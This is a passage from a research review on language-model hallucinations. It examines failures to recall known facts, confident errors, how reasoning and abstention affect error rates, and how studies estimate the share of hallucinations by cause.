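In the second experiment, Simhi and colleagues measured how the models' internal activity differed between right and wrong answers, then shifted it toward the activity seen with right answers. On TriviaQA, this corrected only 13% to 21% of the errors on known questions and 5% to 7% of the errors on other questions. The procedure didn't supply the missing facts, so its larger effect on known questions supports the idea that the models already had them.

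Different prompts also produced different errors. The researchers compared two kinds of prompt on the same model. Of the questions the model knew but got wrong with at least one kind of prompt, it got only 29% to 47% wrong with both. Two different models shared just 9% to 16% of their errors, counting only questions that both models knew. So asking a question in several ways, or asking a second model, should expose many of these errors. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) uses this kind of rephrasing test to separate knowledge that a model can reach from knowledge it lacks.

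### How sure are the models when they are wrong?

In *Trust Me, I'm Wrong* (February 2025), Simhi, Itzhak and colleagues looked for errors that models made with high confidence on questions whose answers the models knew. They used the story about the student and a new prompt in which a child asks for help with a school project. They measured confidence in three ways: the probability of the answer's first token, the gap between that probability and the second most likely token's, and the semantic entropy of repeated answers.

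In 10% to 40% of the errors, the model's confidence was above the cut-off for high confidence. The later *HACK* study used more natural prompts and found a similar range, 9% to 43%.

The researchers deliberately used strict criteria to identify such errors. They discarded apparent errors that resembled the right answer, which removed between 10% and 45% of them. They also raised the cut-off by giving right and wrong answers equal weight when setting it.

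Training a model to follow instructions seems to make the problem worse. In one comparison, about 20% of the base Mistral model's errors had a probability of at least 0.5, while about 20% of the instruction-trained version's errors had a probability of at least 0.9. An abstention rule with a threshold of 0.75 would miss many errors from instruction-trained models, which are the kind people use. The larger Gemma 2 27B was as confident in its errors as the 9B version, or slightly more so.

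When the prompt changes, confident errors recur on the same questions more often than chance would predict. Simhi and colleagues compared the confident errors under their two prompts and found an overlap of 7% to 36%, depending on the model, the questions and the measure. Random samples of the models' errors, of the same size, overlapped by 2% to 13%. This suggests that something about the question or the model produces confident errors, rather than measurement noise alone.

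Still, when the model made a confident error under one prompt, it usually answered correctly or was less confident under the other. A model that answered the question under two different prompts could therefore catch some errors that it would miss by checking only the probability of its first answer.

The paper also reports that methods based on confidence leave many of these errors in place. This is nearly true by definition, since the researchers selected errors that the model made with high confidence. *HACK* is more informative because it tested other methods on the same kind of error. Prompts asking the model to reflect on its answer worked worst. Classifiers trained on the model's internal activity did better than methods based on confidence, and adding more examples of confident errors to the training data improved them slightly. The models' internal activity thus contained some signs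 of error that their confidence did not show, although the best classifier still missed many cases.

### What happens inside the model

In *On Large Language Models' Hallucination with Regard to Known Facts*, Jiang, Qi and colleagues (2024) traced how a right answer gets lost in Llama 2 7B, a chat model from 2023. They wrote several prompts for each fact and kept the facts that the model got right under some prompts and wrong under others.

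The model has 32 layers, which process the text one after another. The researchers converted the model's state after each layer into a ranking of possible next words, to see which word it would have written if it had stopped there. The correct word ranked first in some intermediate layer about 78% of the time when the final answer was right, but only 31% of the time when it was wrong. Most of the errors therefore happened because the model never retrieved the fact. In other cases, the right word came up in the middle layers, but later layers suppressed it.

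A classifier trained on how the output word's probability changed from layer to layer could tell right answers from wrong ones 88% of the time, which again suggests that a failed retrieval can be detected from the model's internal activity.

However, Jiang and colleagues defined hallucination broadly enough to include some abstentions. In one of their examples, the model correctly completed a sentence about the mathematician Isaac Barrow's expertise, but when asked for his professional field, it replied that this was not clear from the information provided. In a hand-sorted sample of about 200 errors, roughly a fifth were uncertain replies of this kind, and only a little over half named a wrong person, place or thing. The 88% therefore measures how well the classifier detects failed recall, which includes abstentions as well as false statements.

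A model can also contain a fact that it almost never states. *Inside-Out* (2025) compared the knowledge in models' internal activity with the knowledge in their answers, and consistently found more in the internal activity. In the extreme case, the internal measure identified the right answer perfectly, but the model was very unlikely to write it even once in many attempts.

When a model knows a fact in other settings but almost never gives it in this one, rewarding right answers can't bring the fact out directly, because there are almost no right answers to reward. A reward for abstaining could still teach the model to say "I don't know" instead of giving a wrong answer.

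### Why reasoning helps a model remember

On WikiProfile, reasoning helped models trained to reason recover 40% to 65% of the facts they had encoded but failed to recall without it. It recovered less than 20% of the facts they had not encoded, so it mostly helped them find what they had stored. The gains were largest where recall had been weakest. Reasoning cut the gap between GPT-5's results in the two directions from 9 percentage points to 2, and the gap between Gemini 3 Pro's results on popular and obscure facts from about 21 points to 12.5.

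It is surprising that reasoning helps models recall facts, because a fact like the name of a band's bassist can't be worked out from anything else. Calderon and colleagues found that reasoning made models trained to reason more consistently right. This ruled out, as the main cause, that reasoning makes answers more varied and so more likely to include the right one by luck. Gemma 3 models, which had no such training and were only prompted to think step by step, more often gave at least one right answer across repeated attempts but were less consistent.

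Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two other explanations. The first is that reasoning gives the model more computation before it answers. They replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with the sentence "Let me think." repeated until it was as long as the original. Accuracy rose from 20.6% without reasoning to 26.2% on SimpleQA Verified, and from 45.7% to 55.4% on EntityQuestions, a set of simpler questions. A single copy of the sentence helped less, so the length mattered. On SimpleQA Verified, the benefit increased with length until about 2,000 tokens and then declined.

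The second explanation is that recalling related facts helps the model recall the missing one. Without reasoning, the model couldn't name the tenth king of Nepal. With reasoning, it listed the kings in order and reached the right one, Birendra. The researchers then removed the statement that revealed the answer and gave the model the remaining facts with reasoning switched off. It still answered correctly, but meaningless text of the same length did not help. Across the two sets of questions, a short list of recalled facts produced most of the benefit of full reasoning.

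Related facts help only if they are true. Gekhman and colleagues used web search to check the facts in the model's reasoning. On EntityQuestions, the final answer was right 71.1% of the time when all the facts were correct, but only 32.2% when at least one was false. Part of this gap arises because hard questions produce both more false facts and more wrong answers. Among attempts at the same question, false facts still made a right answer less likely, but the effect was much smaller. Choosing only attempts whose facts were all correct would have raised accuracy from 56.9% to 59.8%.

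Models do not automatically reason in the way that helps them recall facts. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested four reasoning models with and without an instruction to think step by step. Models don't need this instruction for mathematics or programming, but it improved their recall of facts. Training with a reward for right answers improved their recall further.

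The small model that Wang and colleagues trained got more TriviaQA questions right while answering fewer of them. Better recall may also help explain this result, although the model may have learned some of the facts during training.

### Which recall failures can abstention reach?

In the experiments by Simhi and colleagues, 57% to 91% of the errors on questions whose answers the models knew fell below the cut-off for high confidence. Rewarding "I don't know" could in principle lead the models to abstain instead of making these errors. It would also remove some right answers, because the models were often unsure of those too, and it would leave the high-confidence errors in place.

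The same split may not hold for the best current models. The detailed evidence on confidence comes from small, old models, and the study of GPT-5 and Gemini 3 did not measure confidence. The consistency check by Kalai and colleagues removed about two thirds of GPT-5's errors on SimpleQA. Some of those were probably recall failures, but nobody has separated them from errors about facts that GPT-5 never learned. Repeating the WikiProfile experiment with a stated penalty for wrong answers and permission to abstain could separate the two.

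Even where abstention works, it is often a poor response to a model's uncertainty. Suppose a model is unsure of its first answers to 100 questions about facts it has encoded, and 40 of those answers are right. Suppose reasoning then corrects half of the 60 wrong answers, which is within the range Calderon and colleagues found, and doesn't change any of the right ones. If the model may then abstain, suppose it withholds 20 of the 30 answers that are still wrong and 10 of the 70 that are right.

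| Policy | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Score at a penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer at once | 40 | 60 | 0 | −140 |
| Abstain at once | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Reason, then answer | 70 | 30 | 0 | −20 |
| Reason, then abstain if still unsure | 60 | 10 | 30 | 30 |

If the model abstains immediately, it avoids every error but loses 70 correct answers it could have given. The best policy is for the model to reason when it is unsure, then abstain if it is still unsure. Rewarding only correct answers would already encourage the model to reason. Rewarding abstention as well teaches it to abstain when reasoning doesn't settle the question, which removes 20 more errors but also loses 10 correct answers.

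Calderon and colleagues point out that reasoning takes a lot of compute, so a model should ideally use it only when direct recall is likely to fail. But this again depends on the model being uncertain when it is wrong. A model that wrongly gives the Arctic fox as Greenland's national animal with high confidence will neither abstain nor reason further. Reasoning about every question avoids this dependence and may correct some confident errors, although none of these studies tested it on confident errors separately.

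## What fraction of observed hallucinations falls in these classes?

Researchers have measured different things, so there is no single fraction. Some have sorted errors by cause, such as how many concern a fact the model has stored, a document in the prompt or a step in a calculation. Others have measured how many errors remain when a model may say "I don't know".

### Why the figures differ

Researchers don't agree on what a hallucination is. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* reviewed 91 papers with the word in their titles, published at five major conferences between 2021 and 2025. Of these, 40% counted any factual error, 35% only confident or plausible errors, 21% text that was unfaithful to a source, and 4% text that contradicted itself. A study that counts only text unfaithful to a source will miss invented birthdays, though it will include contradictions of documents.

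The fraction also depends on whether we count false claims or faulty replies. Suppose a model writes a biography with four false claims about facts it never learned, then adds up an invoice wrongly in its next reply. The reasoning error is one of five false claims (20%) but one of two faulty replies (50%).

The classes also overlap. If a model has a court judgment in its prompt and invents a quotation from it, the error is both a bad citation and a contradiction of supplied context. Annotators have to decide which class takes priority if they may choose only one label, and the shares will add up to more than 100% if they may choose several.

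Even with perfect labels, the answer would depend on what people ask. Let u_j be the share of requests that belong to task j, r_j the hallucination rate on that task, and c_jk the share of those hallucinations that belong to class k. The overall share of class k is then

$$s_k = \frac{\sum_j u_j\, r_j\, c_{jk}}{\sum_j u_j\, r_j}.$$

Suppose that a model hallucinates in 60% of its replies to mathematics problems and 25% of its other replies, and that all of the mathematics errors and none of the others are reasoning slips. If 10% of requests are about mathematics, slips make up 21% of hallucinations. If 30% are, slips make up 51%, even though the model's error rate on each kind of request is the same.

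### Hallucinations in real conversations

Ordinary use is the most natural source for an overall share. In *Detecting Hallucinations in Authentic LLM-Human Interactions*, Ren, Gruhlke and Lauscher (2025) built a benchmark, AuthenHallu, from 400 conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of one million real chats from April to August 2023. Each conversation has two questions and two replies. The benchmark labels 251 of the resulting 800 exchanges (31.4%) as hallucinated and assigns each of those to one of three categories.

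| What the reply conflicts with | Exchanges | Share of hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about the world | 157 | 62.5% |
| The user's request or other input | 85 | 33.9% |
| Earlier conversation or the reply's own text | 9 | 3.6% |

About 37% of the hallucinations were therefore not conflicts with facts about the world. The categories describe what a reply conflicts with, and the same kind of conflict can have several causes, so 37% isn't the share of hallucinations that had a cause other than guessing about unknown facts.

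The paper's examples show how far the two can differ. In one, a user asked whether an object falling from 100 metres hits the ground with the same energy it gains when lifted to that height. The model gave the same formula for both but concluded that the energies were different. Annotators labelled this a conflict with facts, though it looks like a reasoning error. In another, a user asked how to make a drug and the model described the drug's effects instead. That counts as a conflict with the input, but a reply that misses the question need not contain a false statement.

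At the low end of a rough range, about 34% of the hallucinations were not guesses about unknown facts. This estimate assumes that half of the 85 conflicts with the input were merely off the point, and it excludes those exchanges. It also assumes that only 13% of the conflicts with facts were recall failures, the share of failed facts that the smallest model in Calderon and colleagues' study had encoded. That gives about 71 of the remaining 208 hallucinations.

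The upper estimate includes all 94 conflicts with the input or the conversation, and assumes that 58% of the conflicts with facts were recall failures, the corresponding share for Gemma 3 27B. That gives 185 of 251, or 74%. The range of a third to three quarters is wide and relies on borrowed figures, but the labels don't support a much narrower one. Including reasoning slips among the conflicts with facts would raise both ends.

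The range applies to models from 2023. AuthenHallu covers 25 of them, and Vicuna-13B, a small open model, produced 45.75% of the conversations. GPT-4 produced 1.25%, or five conversations. Current models make far fewer mistakes in simple arithmetic and know many more facts, so the number of hallucinations and the share in each class have probably both changed.

Mathematics and questions about dates and times had the highest hallucination rates, both 60%, while jokes and greetings had rates near zero. These are rates within each topic, not shares of all hallucinations. The 400 conversations covered 24 topics, with an average of about 33 exchanges per topic. If mathematics had an average number of exchanges, its 60% rate would amount to about 20 hallucinations, or 8% of the total.

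The high rate for dates may have a different cause. Many of those questions seem to have been about the current day or time, which a model can't know unless its prompt or a tool supplies it. When neither does, the model should abstain.

Other features of the sample affect the mixture. Ren and colleagues left out topics that mainly involved writing stories or code, because annotators would struggle to judge those objectively. The sample therefore contains few errors in code. Three people labelled the first 200 conversations and agreed only moderately on whether a reply contained a hallucination (a Fleiss's kappa of 0.59, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance). One of them labelled the rest alone.

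Using models as annotators would allow a larger sample, but the results so far are poor. When Ren and colleagues asked six open models to sort the 251 hallucinations into the three categories, their weighted F1 scores, which penalize both missed cases and false alarms, ranged from 17% to 70%. Labelling every case as a conflict with facts would score about 48%. Two of the six models scored lower than that, and another scored barely higher. Stronger current models might be accurate enough.

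### Asking the same question in other words

Another approach is to test whether a model that gets a question wrong can get it right under other conditions. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* did this with Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 3 12B on questions from TriviaQA and SimpleQA. The researchers reworded each question without adding hints, and varied the instructions and how randomly the model chose its words. They then labelled every question the model initially answered wrongly.

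The paper calls an error a "semantic illusion" if the model was right under at least one condition, and a "confabulation" if it was never right and never expressed doubt. If the model was never right but expressed doubt at least once, the question went into a third group, which the paper does not count as hallucinations.

The first set of labels used three instructions that asked only for an answer. The second set added a fourth, which invited the model to say "I don't know" if it was uncertain. The table gives the shares of questions that the model initially answered incorrectly, with ten rewordings of each question.

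| Behaviour across all conditions | Without the invitation | With the invitation added |
|---|---|---|
| Right at least once | 62% | 64% |
| Never right, never in doubt | 36% | 4% |
| Never right, in doubt at least once | 2% | 32% |

A question stays in the first row once the model has answered it correctly under any condition, so adding conditions can raise the row's percentage but can't lower it. Even if the model had answered "I don't know" every time it saw the invitation, its correct answers under the other three instructions would have kept the first row at 62% or more. The results therefore don't show that the invitation almost eliminated errors about unknown facts and did nothing for errors about facts the model could reach.

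The drop from 36% to 4% is misleading in the other direction, because a single expression of doubt moves a question from the second row to the third, even if the model confidently gives a wrong answer under every other condition. The drop shows that the model can express doubt on most of these questions, but a user who asks once may still get the confident error.

At least 4% of the original errors persisted despite the invitation, because on those questions the model was wrong and showed no doubt under any condition. The true share is probably higher, because the model may also have given confident wrong answers to questions in the other two rows when it saw the invitation.

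The table also shows how much a percentage of "hallucinations" can depend on the definition. If we leave out the third row, as the paper does, semantic illusions make up 63% of hallucinations without the invitation (62 out of 98) and 94% with it (64 out of 68). The number of semantic illusions barely changed, but their share rose because most of the other errors no longer counted.

The 62% also can't be read as the share of recall failures, because some of the right answers may have been lucky. For the typical question in that group, Gemma was right on only 17% of the rewordings and Llama on 13%. If a model picks at random from ten plausible answers, its chance of being right at least once in ten independent attempts is 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or 65%. A real model's attempts are not independent, and many questions have more than ten plausible answers, so luck can't explain every case. But the test can't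 distinguish a fact the model sometimes recalls from one it sometimes guesses. The researchers also assembled the questions to study each type of response, so the shares don't estimate how common the types are in ordinary use.

The labels are better at predicting which remedies will work. Methods based on a model's uncertainty corrected about 30% of the semantic illusions but only 4% of the confabulations. Methods that brought in outside knowledge corrected about 20% of the confabulations. The errors that best fit the description of a confident error were the hardest to detect. After the researchers invited the model to admit doubt, detectors based on uncertainty missed half of the remaining confabulations, compared with about a third before, unsurprisingly, since the errors that remain after such an invitation are those with the weakest signs of doubt.

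### Stable errors and unstable ones

Rewording can also show how many of a model's answers change when the meaning of the question stays the same. In *Rethinking Hallucinations*, Ganesh, Shokri and Farnadi (2026) gave 16 open models multiple-choice questions from eight benchmarks. They paraphrased the questions, shuffled the answer options, or changed the order or choice of the example questions in the prompt. Overall accuracy hardly changed, but many individual answers did. They call this variation in answers prompt multiplicity.

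On Med-HALT, a set of medical questions, Llama 2 13B Chat and Llama 3 8B Instruct were each right about 35% of the time, with a standard deviation between prompts of less than half a percentage point. But Llama 2 changed its answer at least once on 61% of the questions, compared with 31% for Llama 3. A consistency check would catch far more of Llama 2's errors, a difference that the accuracy scores don't show.

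One question described a pregnant woman whose doctors were testing her for Lyme disease. The base version of Llama 3 8B chose different treatments when the order of the options changed. The instruction-trained version chose tetracycline each time, although that drug has known risks in pregnancy. Asking again would reveal the base version's uncertainty but make the instruction-trained version's answer look more reliable.

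Ganesh and colleagues count an answer as stable if two randomly chosen prompts produce the same choice at least 80% of the time. For a model that wavers between two options and gives one of them with probability p, this requires

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 \geq 0.8,$$

so p must be at least about 0.89. By this standard, most of the errors on TruthfulQA were stable, while errors on Med-HALT were much more often unstable. The difference reflects how people chose the questions. TruthfulQA targets popular misconceptions, such as the belief that Rosa Parks was the first person in the American civil rights movement to refuse to give up her bus seat. Claudette Colvin had done so nine months earlier. A researcher who tests models on misconceptions will find mostly stable errors, and one who tests them on difficult medical questions will find many guesses.

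These figures come closer to measuring how resistant errors are than what causes them. A stable error can come from a misconception or a recall failure, and a consistency check would miss it either way. Ganesh and colleagues also found that four simple detection methods distinguished stable from unstable answers more reliably than right from wrong ones.

These figures still don't directly measure what abstention could remove. The share of questions with changing answers includes questions the model initially got right. It also grows with the number of prompts, and the study used 50 for TruthfulQA but 20 for Med-HALT. TruthfulQA had fewer changing answers despite the extra prompts, which strengthens the contrast, though the two tests varied the prompts in different ways. The models are also old, and a multiple-choice test that requires an answer doesn't show what they would do if they could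 decline.

Adding retrieved documents made more answers consistently right, but the remaining errors shifted overall from stable to unstable. Different paraphrases of a question retrieved different documents, which led the model to different answers. Retrieval can therefore turn a confident error into one that a consistency check might catch.

### When the task is to act or to read a case

In some uses of AI, models have few occasions to guess obscure facts. *HalluClear* (Jin, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studied agents that operate phones and computers by looking at the screen, and sorted their failures into eight types. Four are errors of perception: misjudging the state of the whole screen, seeing a button that isn't there, misunderstanding what a button does, and confusing how items relate. The other four are errors of reasoning: ignoring an instruction, contradicting earlier context, reasoning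 badly, and making up facts for lack of outside knowledge.

Only the last type corresponds to a gap in world knowledge, and it didn't stand out for any of the agents the paper discusses in detail. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a general model, the most common perception error was confusing the relations between items. UI-TARS-1.5-7B, a model specialised for screens, had particular trouble following instructions. For example, when told to click on the first slide of a presentation, it tried to open the settings. The paper plots how common each type was but doesn't state the shares, so it supports a ranking of the main problems but not a percentage for missing knowledge.

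Using an automatic judge, Jin and colleagues found hallucinations in 41% to 58% of the responses from three agents, but they had chosen requests on which agents tend to fail. Many of the errors were wrong clicks. If a hallucination is defined more narrowly as a false statement, a wrong click counts only if the agent also described the screen or its plan falsely.

The labels also overlapped. When an agent said it would click a map's "Layers" button but clicked elsewhere, the annotators accepted that it might have misunderstood the button, misjudged its position, or failed to act on its own reasoning. The judges' results depended on who had labelled the examples. Seed-1.8, a candidate judge, matched 74% of one annotator's labels but only 53% of another's.

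Jin and colleagues define a hallucination as an action that the agent "overconfidently" prefers to a clearly better one, but their formal condition requires only that the agent give the bad action a higher probability than the best one. Probabilities of 40% for the bad action and 30% for the best one would qualify. An agent that abstains below 75% confidence would not take the bad action at 40%, so the definition doesn't show how many of the errors would remain if the agent could abstain.

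The study does show that a different kind of training can reduce such errors. The researchers trained each agent to describe the screen, relate it to the task, decide on an action and check that action against its reasoning. They rewarded the agents for following this structure and choosing the right action, with no special credit for abstaining. According to the most accurate judge, hallucination rates fell from 58% to 25% for the general model, and from 54% to 21% and 41% to 22% for the two specialised ones.

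In medicine, too, the task largely determines the class of error. In *Medical Hallucination in Foundation Models and Their Impact on Healthcare*, Kim, Jeong and colleagues (2025) had doctors mark hallucinations in models' answers about case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The models had to put clinical events in order, interpret laboratory results and suggest diagnoses. They received the case along with the task, so a wrong order of events would be a misreading or a reasoning slip. One response misreported an irregular pulse among the patient's emergency findings, which contradicts the supplied context. If the models had to recall the doses of rarely used drugs instead, missing knowledge would presumably account for more of the errors.

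### How the shares compare

The table lists these figures with the main shares from earlier sections. The percentages can't be averaged across rows because their denominators differ.

| Study | Material | Models | What it separates | Share | What the share can be used for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ren and colleagues | 251 hallucinated exchanges from real chats | 25 models from 2023, mostly small | Conflicts with facts, input or conversation | 63%, 34%, 4% | Rough evidence on cause in ordinary use |
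| Calderon and colleagues | Wikipedia facts that a model failed to recall even with reasoning | 13 models, including GPT-5.2 | Encoded facts from facts not encoded | Over 70% encoded for GPT-5.2 | Cause: recall failure |
| Fan and colleagues | Hallucinated claims in answers to research questions | GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 | Failed references from unsupported claims | 37–46% failed references; 12–24% with web search | Type of citation error |
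| *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* | Initially wrong answers to trivia and obscure questions | Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B | Right under some condition, or never right and never in doubt | 62% and 36%; 64% and 4% with the invitation | Weak evidence on cause; the 4% is a minimum for resistance |
| Ganesh and colleagues | Multiple-choice questions | Largest model from each of six open families | Answers that change with the prompt | 17–23% on TruthfulQA; 31–61% on Med-HALT | Stability of answers, right or wrong |
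| Jin and colleagues | Responses to error-prone screen tasks | Three agents with 7 billion parameters | Eight types of perception and reasoning error | No stated shares | Identifying the main problems |
| Simhi and colleagues | Errors on questions a model can answer | Models with 7 to 27 billion parameters | High certainty from low certainty | 9–43% high certainty | Resistance among recall failures |
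| Kalai and colleagues | Errors on SimpleQA | Four frontier models from early 2026 | Errors that a consistency check removes or leaves | 32–67% left | Resistance to one method of abstaining |

A defensible estimate is that a third to three quarters of hallucinations in ordinary chats in 2023 were caused by something other than guessing at unknown facts. When models fail questions about Wikipedia facts, the share of failures in which the model has encoded the fact but doesn't recall it ranges from about 13% for Gemma 3 1B to 87% for Gemini 3 Pro, under a generous test of what a model has encoded.

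A high share of errors in these classes can be a sign of a better model. As models get larger and learn more facts, fewer errors come from missing facts, so recall failures can make up a growing share of errors even while their number falls. Gemini 3 Pro failed to recall almost as many encoded facts as the smallest Gemma model did, but it was missing far fewer facts.

Failed references made up 12% to 46% of hallucinated claims about research, depending mainly on whether the model could search. That range doesn't show what share of all hallucinations involve citations. Similarly, because of how the tests are designed, nearly all errors in a test of summaries are misuses of the document, and nearly all errors in a test of addition are slips.

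The evidence on resistance to abstention mostly concerns short factual questions. After Kalai and colleagues' consistency check, about a third of the SimpleQA errors remained for three models and two thirds for the fourth. In Simhi and colleagues' tests, 9% to 43% of the recall failures came with high certainty. The minimum of 4% from the rephrasing test is compatible with both results because it counts only questions on which the model did not waver under any condition.

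These figures suggest that, for most of the models tested, abstention could remove more than half of the errors on short questions but would leave a substantial minority. They give no comparable range for long answers, answers based on supplied documents, or reasoning.

The two kinds of figure can't be multiplied to conclude that 30% of a model's failures are confident recall failures, because they come from different models and different questions. The 70% is the share of GPT-5.2's failures on Wikipedia facts that were recall failures. The 43% is the share of recall failures that were confident, and it is the highest result among much smaller models on other questions.
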